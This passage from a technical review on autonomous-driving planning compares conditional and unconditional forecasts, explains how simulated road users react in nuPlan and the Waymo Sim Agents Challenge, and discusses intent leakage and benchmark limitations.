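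### What it costs to plan for changes

Planning with fixed trajectories requires one forecast for each candidate, or for each group of similar ones. Planning with policies is harder because the number of possible futures multiplies at every decision. If the ego vehicle has four options at each stage and the other road users have two possible reactions, two stages lead to 64 endings and three lead to 512. Sixteen half-second stages, covering 8 seconds, would lead to about 280 trillion. Hagedorn and colleagues note that both tree planners therefore stop at two stages, and that a vehicle may miss important moments in between.

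Each method avoids this growth by giving something up. DTPP discards most branches and keeps one reaction to each that remains. Rhinehart and colleagues search only among policies that the forecaster's random draws can express. BIBeR replaces the sequence of moves with one choice among complete trajectories. Even so, BIBeR took 257 milliseconds to plan with ten rounds, while nuPlan's planners update every 100 milliseconds. Most of the benefit came from the first round, so a faster version could stop there, but 172 of the 257 milliseconds were spent outside the rounds.

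BIBeR assumes that other drivers weigh progress, comfort and safety much as the ego vehicle does, while the learned models assume that people will respond to the ego vehicle as they did to the drivers in the training data. The learned models' assumption is safer when the ego vehicle's policy stays close to what logged drivers did. The rule to go first only if the human slows early does this, since the human slowed early in 30 of every 100 logged merges and the ego driver went first in 27 of those 30. Starting to merge and then pulling back depends on how people react to a half-finished manoeuvre, which the log may rarely contain.

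## What do simulated road users know about the ego vehicle's future?

Developers can safely study half-finished manoeuvres in a simulator, but they first have to decide how the simulated drivers will respond. Each way of controlling those drivers makes an assumption about what they know of the ego vehicle's future, much as each prediction task does.

Log replay moves the other vehicles along their recorded paths, whatever the ego vehicle does. A planner that treats an unconditional forecast as fixed also assumes that other vehicles won't react to the ego vehicle, though replay uses a single recorded future for each scene.

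The intelligent driver model replaces the recording with a formula:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v_0)^4 − (s\*/s)^2]

s\* = s_0 + v · T + v · Δv / (2√(a · b))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v_0 its driver's desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s\* depends on v and Δv. The constants are the maximum acceleration a, a comfortable braking rate b, a minimum gap s_0 and a following time T. The formula has no term for a car on the ramp, so a simulated driver never slows early to let the ego vehicle in. Once the ego vehicle is in front, the driver always notices it and brakes at the rate the formula gives.

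Learned agents are neural networks trained on driving logs. Many generate each vehicle's next short movement from what all road users have done so far, while the planner under test controls the ego vehicle.

Suppose a planner always goes first in the merge. Its results would depend heavily on the simulator:

| What controls the human driver | Dangerously close passes |
|---|---|
| Log replay | 65.8% |
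| Intelligent driver model, with enough room to brake | 0% |
| Network that receives the whole ego trajectory | 8.2% |
| Network that receives ego movements step by step | 28% |

The last figure is correct if the network has learned perfectly from a log that records every common cause. The first two err in the directions that *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes. Replayed drivers look far more aggressive than real ones because they never deviate from their recorded paths, while rule-based drivers are too accommodating.

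### The rules of the Sim Agents Challenge

Montali and colleagues set up a public competition to encourage something in between. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next 8 seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users including the ego vehicle. The simulation has to proceed step by step, so software that draws each vehicle's whole future at the start doesn't qualify. Entrants also have to keep the ego vehicle's policy separate from the model of everyone else, the same split that gives the forecast for a policy. Each may depend on the past but not on the other's movement in the same step. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, this rule exists because the model of the other road users should, in principle, also work with new releases of the ego vehicle's software. A developer can then replace the planner without changing the rest of the simulator.

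The rule is easy to break by accident. One entrant, CAD, generated futures and rejected those that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove crashes that the ego vehicle caused and make its driving look safer than it is. Suppose that in the merge the ego vehicle always goes first and the software discards every close pass. The share of close passes falls from 28% to zero, and the share of humans who slow early rises from 30% to 0.30/0.72, or 42%. The simulated humans appear to have anticipated the ego vehicle's decision, although no network received it as input.

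### How the challenge scores realism

The organizers call a simulator realistic if its futures have the same distribution as real ones. Each scene has only one recorded future, so they measure how probable that future is under the simulator. In 2023 they compared nine quantities, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. Waymo has since added red-light violations.

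For each quantity, the software sorts the simulated values into bins. If q(k) is the share of values in bin k, and k_t is the bin that contains the recorded value at step t, the score for one road user is

m = [ Π_t q(k_t) ]^(1/T)

where T is the number of steps. The total is a weighted average of such scores, and in 2023 collisions and road departures counted double.

The bins combine all 32 simulations and all time steps, because Montali and colleagues did not want to penalize a driver for doing the right thing slightly earlier or later, so even a perfect copy of the log scores below 1. If the logged car stands still for 4 seconds and then drives at a steady speed for 4, half the values fall in each of two bins and a perfect copy gets a speed score of 0.5. A simulated car that drove first and stopped afterwards would also score 0.5. The speed score alone therefore doesn't show whether a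 driver braked before or after another car cut in, though the distances between vehicles may give some indication.

The challenge also lets entrants control the ego vehicle and scores it the same way as the other road users. The separation rule lets someone insert an unfamiliar planner, but the score doesn't measure what happens when they do. Montali and colleagues suggested testing entries with ego policies that the entrants don't control.

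According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. In May 2026, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, reported the highest realism in their comparison of leaderboard results:

| Simulator | Realism score |
|---|---|
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 |
| TrajTok | 0.7861 |
| SMART with CAT-K training | 0.7856 |
| UniMM | 0.7839 |
| SMART, retrained | 0.7824 |

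RLFTSim improves SMART, the step-by-step forecaster, by trial and error, using the realism score as the reward. The score is calculated for a whole set of simulations, so RLFTSim leaves out one simulation at a time and rewards those whose absence lowers the score most.

The leading scores are so close that their order means little. On Waymo's validation data, the standard error of such a score is about 0.0003, half the gap between the top two. The scores also have little room to improve, since copies of the recorded future score only 0.829 on a sample of the validation scenes. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that scores may be levelling off partly because the measure is inadequate.

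### Realistic traffic can still react badly

*ReactSim-Bench* shows what the realism score does not measure by imposing ego trajectories that differ from the log. Zhang and colleagues ran six learned simulators in two setups. In the first, the simulator controlled every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, as in Waymo's challenge. In the second, the ego vehicle followed the imposed trajectory and the simulator controlled only the rest. The collision columns give the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault. The error is the average distance from the log in the first setup.

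| Simulator | Error | Collisions, simulator controls all | Collisions, imposed ego trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 0.983 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| SMART with CAT-K training | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |

All six models reacted better than log replay, so they had learned something about responding to the ego vehicle. But the three closest to the log had 11 to 15 times as many collisions when they didn't control the ego vehicle as when they did. MTR was the furthest from the log but reacted almost as well as those three.

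Zhang and colleagues explain that a simulator controlling every vehicle can rely on its own forecast for the ego vehicle and coordinate the other vehicles around it. When an outside planner controls the ego vehicle, that forecast may be wrong. They also chose the imposed trajectories to create conflicts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from lost coordination and how much from harder situations.

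What simulated drivers know about the ego vehicle also depends on how often they observe the scene. Many networks plan several steps at once and carry them out before observing again, so the drivers can't respond to what the ego vehicle does in between. On *ReactSim-Bench*, simulators generally reacted better when they replanned more than once a second, although very frequent replanning let errors build up in some of them. In the 2023 challenge, frequent replanning was a clear disadvantage. A baseline that Montali and colleagues built from the forecaster Wayformer scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second and 0.338 when it replanned ten times. Another entrant, MTR+++, scored 0.608 while replanning only once every 2 seconds, which is long enough for an ego vehicle to move into a gap before the driver behind can respond.

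### Using a simulation as the forecast

A planner can also run such a simulation on board to predict the next few seconds. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) move the ego vehicle along a candidate trajectory while a learned driver model controls each of the other vehicles. Every 0.2 seconds, each driver model observes the vehicles and road markings within 30 metres and chooses an acceleration and a steering angle. It receives the ego vehicle's position and speed but not its plan, so the planner gets an interventional forecast, as it does when a step-by-step model overwrites the ego vehicle's moves.

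The researchers trained the driver model on recordings of 36,279 vehicles at 11 locations, including roundabouts, merges and intersections without signals. One network drives, and a second is trained to distinguish its actions from those of real drivers. The first is rewarded when the second classifies its actions as a real driver's. Because the first network trains in simulation, it also learns to recover from situations missing from the recordings. Over 10 seconds, 0.65% of its vehicles collided, compared with 10.61% for a network that only copied recorded actions. Their position errors after 10 seconds were similar, at 13.6 and 14.4 metres respectively.

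In one example, the ego vehicle is about to turn right at an all-way stop while an oncoming car is about to turn left into the same exit. If the ego vehicle proceeds, the other car gives way in the forecast. If the ego vehicle brakes for 5 seconds, the other car goes first and the car behind it can also set off sooner. The two forecasts are similar for the first 2 seconds and then diverge, as one would expect if drivers respond only to motion they have seen.

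Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that the ego vehicle could also adapt its plan during the simulation. The planner would then get a forecast for a policy, which could include starting to merge and pulling back. But they use only fixed plans in their experiments, because they leave the design of a safe, cooperative planner to future work.

Even with a low collision rate, the drivers may not react as people do. In training, vehicles that crash leave the simulation and stop earning rewards, and the researchers added a constant reward at each step to encourage survival. Drivers trained this way may avoid close passes that people would make. Montali and colleagues raise the same concern about challenge entries designed to minimize collisions, since real traffic includes distracted drivers. The 30-metre limit, however, may make a simulated driver notice a stopped vehicle later than a person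 would, because a driver travelling at 15 metres per second covers that distance in 2 seconds.

### When other drivers can read the plan

Test engineers often want a particular event, such as a late cut-in, and newer simulators let them describe it in words. The driver behind should brake only when the cut-in becomes visible. Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) report in *CaFe* that this driver sometimes slows beforehand, because the simulator's network passes information about the instruction to other vehicles. The early braking opens a gap and removes the danger the engineer wanted to test.

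Tung and colleagues call this intent leakage. A simulator is free of it if, for every vehicle i at every step,

p(next move of i | scene so far, random numbers, all instructions) = p(next move of i | scene so far, random numbers, i's own instruction)

Vehicles may still anticipate one another. If a car slows and lines up for a turn, other drivers can use that motion to predict the turn, because it is already part of the scene.

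A single simulation rarely reveals a leak, since early braking can look perfectly natural. Removing the instruction doesn't settle the matter either, because the instructed car then drives differently and others may rightly respond. The paired test avoids this problem:

1. Run the scene with the instructions.
2. Run it again without them, using the same random numbers, but make the instructed vehicles repeat their movements from the first run.
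3. Compare the positions of the other vehicles.

Tung and colleagues built four versions of one simulator, which differ in the information available to vehicles about one another, and ran them on 1,000 Waymo scenes. The table gives the share of nearby moving vehicles without instructions whose final positions differed by more than half a metre between the two runs. These vehicles are shown identical motion in both runs, so any difference comes from the instructions.

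| What vehicles can read about others | Displaced after 1 s | Displaced after 8 s | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their instructions | 22.2% | 82.7% | 0.7651 |
| Their planned movements | 0.1% | 26.7% | 0.7628 |
| Their past movements only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7475 |
| Forecasts based on past movements (CaFe) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7631 |

Private instructions can still leak if other vehicles can read the plans they produce. The version with the most leakage also had the highest realism score, so it would rank above the others on a leaderboard. The first two rows test reproductions of published simulators' designs, not the original simulators. The researchers tested ECoSim as published, and it displaced 22.6% of vehicles after 8 seconds.

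CaFe replans every second and prevents the leak by running its network twice each time. The first run forecasts every vehicle's motion from its past motion, without using any instructions. Any observer could make these forecasts, and CaFe treats them as beliefs. In the second run, each vehicle plans with its own instruction and only the beliefs about the others. CaFe carries out the first second of this private plan, then updates the beliefs from the new motion.

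The beliefs also make reactions safer. Tung and colleagues replayed 500 interactions in which one vehicle had an instruction and another had to respond. The responding vehicle hit the instructed one in 5.8% of simulations with CaFe, compared with 9.8% when vehicles had access only to past movements. When all vehicles moved freely, the responding vehicle never changed course before the instructed one with CaFe, but did so in 2.6% of simulations when it had access to planned movements.

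However, CaFe's instructions had a modest effect. Vehicles performed the requested behaviour within a second of the requested time in 40.8% of cases, compared with 38.0% for the same network without instructions. A simulator can also pass the paired test and still react wrongly, for example if the log omits the wave in the merge.

### Goals for some drivers but not others

Goals give engineers another way to control a simulated vehicle. Ahmadi and colleagues trained some versions of RLFTSim to receive the goal's coordinates and others to receive a flag on the piece of road nearest the goal. With the flag, engineers can give goals to only some of the vehicles in a scene, because a vehicle without a flagged piece of road just drives realistically.

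The researchers used each vehicle's recorded final position as its goal. Without goals, 16.6% of vehicles did not pass within 2 metres of it. With flags and a reward for passing the goal, the share fell to 9.2% and realism hardly changed, falling from 0.7830 to 0.7819. With coordinates and the same reward, 10.5% missed and realism fell to 0.7776.

A harder test used 100 scenes in which the ego vehicle had to make a manoeuvre that the recorded driver had not chosen. The original SMART passed the goal in 43% of attempts, the version with flags in 64% and the version with coordinates in 75%. The coordinates therefore gave engineers more control in unfamiliar situations, but reduced realism somewhat.

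Using recorded final positions as goals can reveal how an interaction ended. Using destinations without an arrival time mostly avoids this. RLFTSim's training may add to the problem because it also picks the most realistic of several simulations and uses the vehicles' final positions as new goals. A vehicle may have reached its final position only because another made room.

Goals can also leak between vehicles. If the network gives one driver access to features that contain another's goal, that driver can react too early, as with a written instruction. Ahmadi and colleagues measured realism and how often vehicles reached their goals, neither of which would detect this. Tung and colleagues say their approach could cover goal points but have not tested it.

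### Generating the scene from ego actions

Driving world models generate future scenes, often as camera images, and many take the ego vehicle's actions as input. GAIA-2 (2025) generates views from several cameras. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) cites systems from 2026 including X-World, which also models several camera views; AutoWorld, which simulates the movements of traffic; and ReactDrive, the video generator that predicts the other vehicles' reactions from the full sequence of ego actions.

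Some systems leave those reactions to other software. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) generates the internal data from which a driving system plans, instead of images, and takes only 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. Its input includes the surrounding vehicles' positions at the moment being generated. If those positions come from a log, the ego vehicle's actions change its own view but not how the other vehicles behave, as in earlier forms of log replay. For the traffic to react, a separate simulator has to move the vehicles first. Wu and colleagues also note that generators which produce a whole clip in advance, such as Drive-WM and DreamForge, can't easily incorporate changes partway through.

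In September 2026, Ma and colleagues argued that a model that accepts an action as input does not necessarily show how the world would respond to it. In the merge, two world models could both accept the command to go first, but one might generate close passes in 8.2% of its scenes and the other in 28%, and each scene could look convincing.

Researchers have begun to test responses to unusual ego actions. But BranchDrive and the test by Zhang, Cui and colleagues use simulated traffic, and *ReactSim-Bench* covers models that output trajectories, not video. None of the three compares a model's output with what real drivers did when a car forced its way in.

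## Does the choice make driving safer or more efficient in closed-loop tests?

Tests of planners leave the same gap because they nearly always simulate the other drivers. In these tests, basing the forecast on the ego vehicle's plan has made little difference in routine traffic. It has helped somewhat in dense lane changes, mainly by letting the ego vehicle get further. The evidence that this approach prevents collisions is weak, and in one test with uncooperative drivers, simple versions of it led to more collisions than a fixed forecast did.

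### The tests and their scores

nuPlan takes its scenes from recorded traffic, and researchers usually report results on fixed selections of them. Val14 has 1,118 scenes, with up to 100 of each of 14 types, and most involve little interaction. Test14-hard keeps the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100, on which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored lowest. interPlan consists of nuPlan scenes that its designers altered by hand, adding parked cars, jaywalkers, accident sites and dense traffic. The usual version has 80 scenes and the full one 335. A subset of 30 lane changes covers light, medium and heavy traffic equally. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from reactive simulation, in which the other vehicles follow the intelligent driver model.

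Each scene receives a score from 0 to 100, which is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). Some failures, such as an at-fault collision with another vehicle, reduce the score to zero. The time-to-collision measure checks whether the ego vehicle ever comes within about a second of hitting something, assuming constant speeds and directions. interPlan also counts the lane changes the ego vehicle needs to make to reach its goal.

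### Five manoeuvres, five forecasts

*INTERACT*, from September 2026, compares forecasts directly by changing the forecast and leaving the rest of the planner alone. The planner works in four steps:

1. It combines the lanes available to the ego vehicle with five target speeds, then picks five trajectories that differ as much as possible. Each of these "anchors" lasts 4 seconds and represents one manoeuvre, such as an early lane change.
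2. The forecaster SMART generates one joint future of the other road users for each anchor, with the ego vehicle's moves overwritten to follow it.
3. An optimizer refines each anchor against its own forecast. In each of ten rounds it tries 24 variations, keeps the best six and searches near them in the next round.
4. The planner picks the refined trajectory with the highest score.

The optimizer tries 1,200 variations in all, but the planner needs only five forecasts. This works if other drivers respond to the manoeuvre and not to its exact details. To keep that assumption plausible, the optimizer maximizes

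J(x) = S(x, y_i) − λ · d(x, a_i)

where x is the refined trajectory, a_i is the anchor, y_i is the forecast for that anchor, and S is a smoothed version of the driving score. The average distance between x and the anchor is d, and λ is normally 0.1. If an anchor leads to a collision in its own forecast, λ is zero, so the optimizer can move as far away as it needs to.

The table compares this planner with two versions that use the same forecast for every anchor. One gets its forecast from a learned model that doesn't take the ego vehicle's plan as input, and the other assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity.

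| Forecast | Test14-hard score | Lane-change score | Lane-change progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on each anchor | 85.35 | 89.07 | 80.34 |
| Learned, unconditional | 85.49 | 84.71 | 74.22 |
| Constant velocity | 84.11 | 85.28 | 78.29 |

On Test14-hard, the planner scored about the same with the unconditional forecast as with the conditioned one (0.14 points higher). On the 30 lane changes, it scored 4.36 points lower with the unconditional forecast. None of the three versions had an at-fault collision there, so conditioning made the planner more efficient but not measurably safer. The planner also scored higher on lane changes with a constant-velocity forecast than with the learned unconditional one, perhaps because the learned forecast predicts how other drivers would react to an ego vehicle that stays in its lane.

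*INTERACT* attributes the 4.36-point loss mainly to progress, which fell by 6.12, but under nuPlan's standard weights that fall accounts for only 1.9 points. Comfort and time to collision did not change, so the rest probably comes from measures missing from the comparison, such as whether the ego vehicle completed its lane changes.

Having good manoeuvres to choose from mattered more than the kind of forecast. Removing the anchors lowered the score by 13.35 points on Test14-hard and 12.19 on lane changes, while skipping the refinement lowered it by 2.92 and 4.95, respectively.

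Setting λ to zero for every anchor, which lets the plan move further from its anchor, raised progress on Test14-hard by 4.0 points but lowered time-to-collision compliance by 6.3 points there and 6.7 on lane changes. The forecast doesn't change during refinement, so the other drivers in it keep reacting to the original anchor. For example, if the anchor moves the ego vehicle towards the next lane early, the forecast may show the driver behind slowing down in response. The optimizer can then delay the move and cut in sharply, while the forecast still shows the driver making room. The optimizer tends to find such errors because it searches for the highest score. A stricter limit, with λ at 0.5, reduced progress on Test14-hard by 2.5 points without improving safety.

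The planner still draws only one future for each anchor, a weakness that the limit doesn't address. In the merge, a perfect step-by-step forecaster would predict the human making room in 72% of draws, and in those draws the plan to go first would look entirely safe. A planner that draws again every tenth of a second would soon get a draw in which the human makes room.

It is also too slow for nuPlan's update rate. SMART takes 17.2 milliseconds for each half-second step, and the planner uses ten steps. With anchor generation and refinement, the total is about 236 milliseconds, even when all five anchors run in parallel.

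### Two more comparisons, with different traffic

Yu, Jordan and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *HYPE*, using 200 nuPlan scenes with moving traffic. One network proposes three ego trajectories, and another predicts which patches of road other vehicles will occupy over the next 3 seconds. A tree search then adjusts the proposals to avoid those patches. Giving the occupancy network the ego proposal raised the reactive score from 90.36 to 91.27 and reduced the collision rate from 1.5% to 0.5%, or from three scenes to one. Adding the route to the proposal network had raised the score more, from 87.36 to 90.36.

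When the other vehicles replayed the log, four scenes ended in a collision with either forecast. This is mild evidence that the planner had not learned to count on other drivers' cooperation. Replayed drivers never make room, so a planner that counted on them to do so should have hit them more often.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* included some less cooperative simulated drivers. With these drivers, planners that conditioned on the ego plan in simpler ways had more collisions on the ramp than a planner with a fixed forecast. They also merged more tightly, leaving an average of 7.1 to 7.8 metres to the other vehicle afterwards, compared with 14.8 metres with the fixed forecast. The full planner left about 7 metres and had no collisions.

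There were few runs, but the pattern makes sense. A driver that follows the intelligent driver model always brakes once the ego vehicle is in front, so a planner that expects too much cooperation usually gets it. The planner's mistake becomes apparent when the other driver doesn't cooperate.

### Perfect forecasts that did not help

In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested whether better forecasts improve driving by replacing the forecasts inside existing planners with perfect ones. For replayed traffic, the perfect forecast was the recording. For reactive traffic, they used the intelligent driver model to compute vehicles' responses to the ego vehicle and took pedestrians' movements from the log. In a third condition, they set every forecast to zero. One of the planners, DIPP, starts from a learned plan and uses an optimizer to move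 it away from the forecast positions of other road users.

| Planner | Val14: learned | Val14: perfect | Val14: none | interPlan: learned | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| GameFormer | 34.98 | 34.82 | 26.71 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |
| DIPP | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

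All the planners did worse without forecasts than with learned ones, so the planners were using them. Part of the drop may have come from replacing the forecasts with zeros, which the networks were not trained on. Replacing the learned forecasts with perfect ones raised scores by at most 1.4 points, and it lowered DTPP's score by 4 points on Val14 and 12 on interPlan. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when given the pedestrian's true path but avoided the collision when it used its own inaccurate forecast.

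The simulated drivers cannot explain this, because DTPP's score also fell, from 64.54 to 53.65, when the traffic replayed the log and the forecast was the log itself. More likely, DTPP learned how to weigh risks from its own forecasts and so adapted to their errors. On interPlan, perfect forecasts reduced its collisions and improved its time to collision, but its total score still fell. Distelzweig and colleagues mention DTPP's learned cost function as a possible limitation but look for a cause that the planners share.

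They find it in the plans that the planners consider. In one interPlan scene, the ego vehicle had to change lanes several times, but none of the learned planners they show included a lane change among its 15 trajectories, so no forecast could have helped them choose one. They then extended PDM-Closed with smooth trajectories into neighbouring lanes and called the result SPDM. Its interPlan score rose from 42.00 with 15 candidates to 63.66 with 60, although it still assumed that other vehicles would keep their velocity. With 60 candidates, all in the current lane, the original PDM-Closed scored only 42.96.

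Part of the explanation is also that Val14 leaves little room for better forecasts to raise scores. In replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92.84 with constant-velocity forecasts and 93.80 with perfect ones. It can't use a perfect forecast in reactive traffic, because the other vehicles' future depends on a plan it hasn't chosen yet. interPlan leaves far more room for improvement, so the planners' own limitations explain more of the result there. The results from *INTERACT* fit this account, because its planner can choose lane changes and the forecast made a difference in the scenes that required them.

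### Checking plans as if nobody will yield

BIBeR's rounds of best responses can make it overestimate how much others will cooperate. A variant, BIBeR-CV, first discards ego plans that look unsafe if everyone else keeps their current velocity. *Driving is a Game* compares both with SPDM, which relies on constant-velocity forecasts alone, in tests where either the intelligent driver model (IDM) or SMART controls the other vehicles.

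| Test | Traffic | SPDM | BIBeR | BIBeR-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | IDM | 92.72 | 89.79 | 92.75 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 80.75 | 79.57 | 83.00 |
| Lane changes | IDM | 84.07 | 81.17 | 84.53 |
| Val14 | SMART | 88.53 | 87.36 | 89.57 |
| Test14-hard | SMART | 75.01 | 75.72 | 76.25 |
| Lane changes | SMART | 63.40 | 70.03 | 66.04 |

In IDM traffic, the planner that ignores reactions beat BIBeR on all three tests. Adding the filter more than made up the difference, and on Val14 it improved both progress and time to collision. With SMART traffic, the filter still helped on Val14 and Test14-hard, but not on lane changes. In the 30 lane-change scenes, BIBeR avoided time-to-collision violations in 26, while SPDM and BIBeR-CV each avoided them in 20. BIBeR was collision-free in 29, SPDM in 28 and BIBeR-CV in 27.

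Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the filter's success to IDM vehicles moving much as a constant-velocity forecast predicts. They measured forecast errors a tenth of a second ahead and found the constant-velocity forecast more accurate than BIBeR's learned predictor in both kinds of traffic. But hardly any car changes speed noticeably in a tenth of a second, and the learned predictor outputs only two positions per second, with interpolated points in between. A comparison at 2 or 3 seconds would be more informative about merging.

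The filter is a useful safeguard even with crude forecasts. In the merge, a constant-velocity check would reject going first while the human keeps speed and allow it once the human has slowed enough. The ego vehicle would then go first in about 30% of merges, with no close passes, and the planner would not need an estimate of how often people brake for a car that pushes in. Checking the whole plan would also prevent the ego vehicle from starting to merge to see how the human responds, but checking only the part of the plan it can't undo would allow this.

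However, the check assumes constant velocity, which is not the worst case, so it can fail when another driver speeds up to close a gap or moves into the same gap from the other side. This may be why the filter did badly in lane changes among SMART vehicles, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

### Driving without a forecast

TerraZero's planner is a single network that learned to drive in simulation by trial and error, with no separate forecast. Its scores of 94.19 on Val14 and 70.87 on 80 interPlan scenes are among the highest published. *INTERACT* scores lower on both tests, with 93.18 and 58.29, but higher on the full set of 335 interPlan scenes, with 79.11 against TerraZero's 71.31.

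TerraZero probably scores well because of how it learns. Leaving out the forecast doesn't explain its scores, since other planners without one do far worse. PlanTF, which imitates logged drivers, gets 76.95 on Val14 and 30.53 on interPlan. During training, TerraZero acts and other vehicles respond, so it can't confuse a gap that opened for a logged driver with one that will open for it. It therefore learns from interventions, as a planner should. But the responses come from copies of itself and from rule-based vehicles, some of which follow the intelligent driver model, which also controls the traffic in the tests. Wu and colleagues also trained it with construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, and acknowledge that interPlan's scenes resemble this training.

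A network can also forecast internally without producing a forecast as output. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such forecasts in three networks: one that imitates drivers, one trained by trial and error, and SMART. They did not test TerraZero. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a network's internal activity which of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, another vehicle would occupy 1 to 4 seconds later. Probes did better with the internal activity than with the raw input, so the networks do compute something like a forecast.

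For the imitation and trial-and-error networks, these forecasts came too late in dangerous situations. The signal for nearby vehicles was weak or scattered between 4 and 2 seconds before a collision and became clear only in the last second. Both networks also left the road more often when the researchers removed all other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. They had apparently learned to use other traffic as a cue for where to drive.

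Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal forecast for one vehicle and used another probe to read the ego vehicle's plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error network and 40 of 64 for SMART. In most cases, they made the other vehicle appear to head into the ego vehicle's path. In the other 34, they corrected a wrong forecast, which often restored a sensible plan.

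This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that a network's internal forecasts influence its plans. But the researchers read the new plans from the network and did not drive them, so the experiment doesn't show that better internal forecasts prevent collisions. The late signals also come only from drives that ended in a collision, so a network might detect danger early most of the time and crash in the few cases where it doesn't.

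### How far to trust the simulated drivers

Replaying the recorded human driver's route scores poorly in reactive simulation when the other vehicles follow the intelligent driver model (IDM). *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that the replay scores only 75.86 on Test14-random, a set of ordinary scenes, while PDM-Closed scores 91.64. When learned agents replace the IDM vehicles, the replay scores 94.25 and PDM-Closed scores 90.62. A replayed driver can't adapt to traffic that departs from the recording, so part of its low score with IDM vehicles is due to their behaving differently from the recorded traffic.

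The intelligent driver model (IDM) also leaves out much of what makes an interaction difficult. IDM vehicles follow the centre of their lane. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that nuPlan doesn't make pedestrians and cyclists reactive because they often behave uncooperatively, which is hard to model. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) warns that IDM reactions can make the surrounding vehicles behave unnaturally. According to *CaRL* (2025), planners that imitate logged drivers score 85 to 90 in replayed traffic but have trouble adapting to IDM vehicles. A low score in IDM traffic may therefore mean only that the traffic was unfamiliar to the planner.

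Tests in learned traffic don't resolve the question, because the results depend on the traffic model. On Test14-hard, PlanTF scores about 61 in IDM traffic. *Driving is a Game* reports 57.50 for PlanTF when SMART controls the other vehicles, below PDM-Closed's 73.99. *nuPlan-R* reports 73.41 for PlanTF with its own learned agents, above PDM-Closed's 67.33. These changes across traffic models are larger than any gain from conditioning in the comparisons above.

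*Driving is a Game* found lower lane-change scores in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic for every planner it tested in both, except GameFormer and Diffusion Planner. DTPP's score fell from 67.88 to 45.94 and BIBeR's from 81.17 to 70.03. These drops would be expected if IDM drivers yield too readily, but nobody has checked whether SMART drivers yield as often as people do.

### Few scenes, mixed scores and almost no road data

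In a set of 30 scenes, each scene counts for 3.3 percentage points on a pass-or-fail measure, so the 6.7-point loss in time-to-collision compliance on lane changes comes from two scenes. A planner with no collisions in 30 scenes could still have a true collision rate of almost 10%. The difference between three collisions and one in *HYPE* could easily be chance. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a collision rate of 1.5% from one of 0.5% takes about 1,500 scenes for each version, more than Val14 contains.

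Results for the same planner also vary from paper to paper. DTPP's reactive score on Val14 is 68.23 in the perfect-forecast study, 66.09 in *Driving is a Game* and 85.91 in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. This variation affects rankings that combine results from several papers, but not comparisons within one planner, such as those in *INTERACT* and *HYPE*.

A single score can also hide a poor trade between safety and progress. Suppose one planner never crashes but covers only 80% of the expected distance, while another covers all of it but causes a collision in one scene out of 20. If they do equally well on everything else, the first scores 93.75 points in nuPlan and the second scores 95. nuPlan also counts only at-fault collisions, which normally excludes those where the ego vehicle is hit from behind. The merge could end in such a collision if the ego vehicle pushes in and the human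 doesn't brake in time.

Road tests could answer some of these questions, but there is little evidence from them. *Int2Planner* (2025) describes several hundred kilometres of urban driving with a planner that combines prediction and planning. Each car had an operator on board and was monitored by a remote system. The trial shows that such a planner can run on a real car, but it involved only one planner, so it can't show whether a different kind of forecast would have led to better driving. The distance is also far too short to measure a collision rate.

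A more useful trial would switch between two kinds of forecast in the same car on the same routes, and record how hard the drivers behind brake after each merge. Hard braking is much more common than collisions, so a difference would show up sooner. The trial would also measure how real people react when an autonomous vehicle moves in front of them.
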